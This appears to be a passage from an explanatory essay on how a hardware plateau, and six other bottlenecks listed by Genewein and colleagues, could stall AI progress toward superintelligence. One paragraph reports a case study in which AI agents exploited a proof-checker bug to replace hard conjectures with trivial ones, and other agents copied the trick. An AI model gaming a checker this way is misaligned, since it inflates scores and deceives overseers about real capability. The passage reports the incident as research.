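A plateau would probably affect faster minds most, because a human-level AI could no longer reach Bostrom's weak superintelligence just by moving to newer processors. Buying more chips is a poor alternative because many steps in a line of thought depend on earlier steps, so the added chips could spend most of their time waiting for results. Further gains in speed would have to come from programs that need fewer steps.

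Copies of an AI are easier to buy, since each can run on its own chips. But without better chips or more efficient programs, a million copies cost about a million times as much to run as one, so budgets and electricity limit their number. This would hinder one route Genewein and colleagues describe, in which individual AIs stay near human level but reach superintelligence together because there are so many of them.

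A fixed number of AIs could still become more capable as a group. Genewein and colleagues suggest that if members specialise, each task takes fewer resources, and the group can use what it saves to add members or create new specialisms. They aren't sure how much this would help, because AI groups today gain mostly from working in parallel and not from real specialisation.

AIs can also build on stored work. Later systems can reuse a proof or a software tool instead of recreating it, and developers can train the next model on the best results of the last one. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by learning from its own games, without changing its basic design. Fixed hardware would limit how much new material AIs could produce each year, but the total would keep growing.

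A better kind of algorithm is the route to superintelligence that depends least on new chips. Genewein and colleagues mention possible new designs that would learn from much less data or use much less energy. Researchers would still need compute to test them, and nobody can predict when such a discovery will happen. A plateau might encourage the search, since developers who can't scale up the old approach have more reason to look for a new one.

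### Stalls with other causes

AI progress could also stall while chips keep improving. Genewein and colleagues list seven potential bottlenecks between AGI and superintelligence. A hardware plateau falls under only one, the growing demand for money and natural resources. The table lists the other six, with an assessment of whether better chips would help with each.

| Bottleneck | What goes wrong | Would better chips help? |
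|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good new training material | Partly, because they can use computing power to generate more |
| Paradigm | Large pre-trained neural networks can't reach AGI | Only by speeding up the search for an alternative |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Yes, if AI systems do much of the research |
| Abstraction | AI trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Not directly, though large groups of AIs might still progress |
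| Evaluation | Nobody can reliably score superhuman work | Very little |
| Deliberate slowdown | Governments or companies restrict development | No |

Genewein and colleagues don't claim to know which of these would stop progress and which would only slow it. The data problem is probably the most closely tied to hardware. They cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out this decade, and the main substitutes are simulations and AI-generated material. Both use a lot of compute, so a hardware plateau would make a data shortage harder to overcome.

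Hardware also affects how quickly AI could make up for research getting harder. Genewein and colleagues cite a finding that keeping Moore's law going takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the rate they use, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. If only algorithms improved, at threefold a year, the same increase would take about 32 months. Either way, the additional researchers would still have to wait for experiments.

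The abstraction problem is more speculative. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on only the science known before Newton, and think it highly unlikely that the model would work out general relativity. If AI systems have to discover new concepts from raw observations, they also have to test those concepts in the physical world, and faster processors don't speed up chemical reactions.

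More computing power can make the evaluation problem worse. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but had no way to stop the cheating. A larger group with the same checker would have had more chances to find the bug, and its scores would have risen without any improvement in its mathematics.

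*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats a deliberate slowdown as a choice about how a company divides its compute between serving customers, advancing the frontier and safety. A company can slow down without giving up any hardware by moving chips from frontier development to safety research, and it can move them back later.

The cause of a stall affects how suddenly progress could resume. If hardware price-performance grew 1.5-fold a year, it would rise 7.6-fold during a five-year pause in AI development, and developers could use all of that gain when the pause ended. After a five-year hardware plateau, they would have no such gain to use. Sandberg suggested in 2010 that society might deliberately slow Moore's law to prevent a dangerous overhang, but he doubted that anyone would want to.
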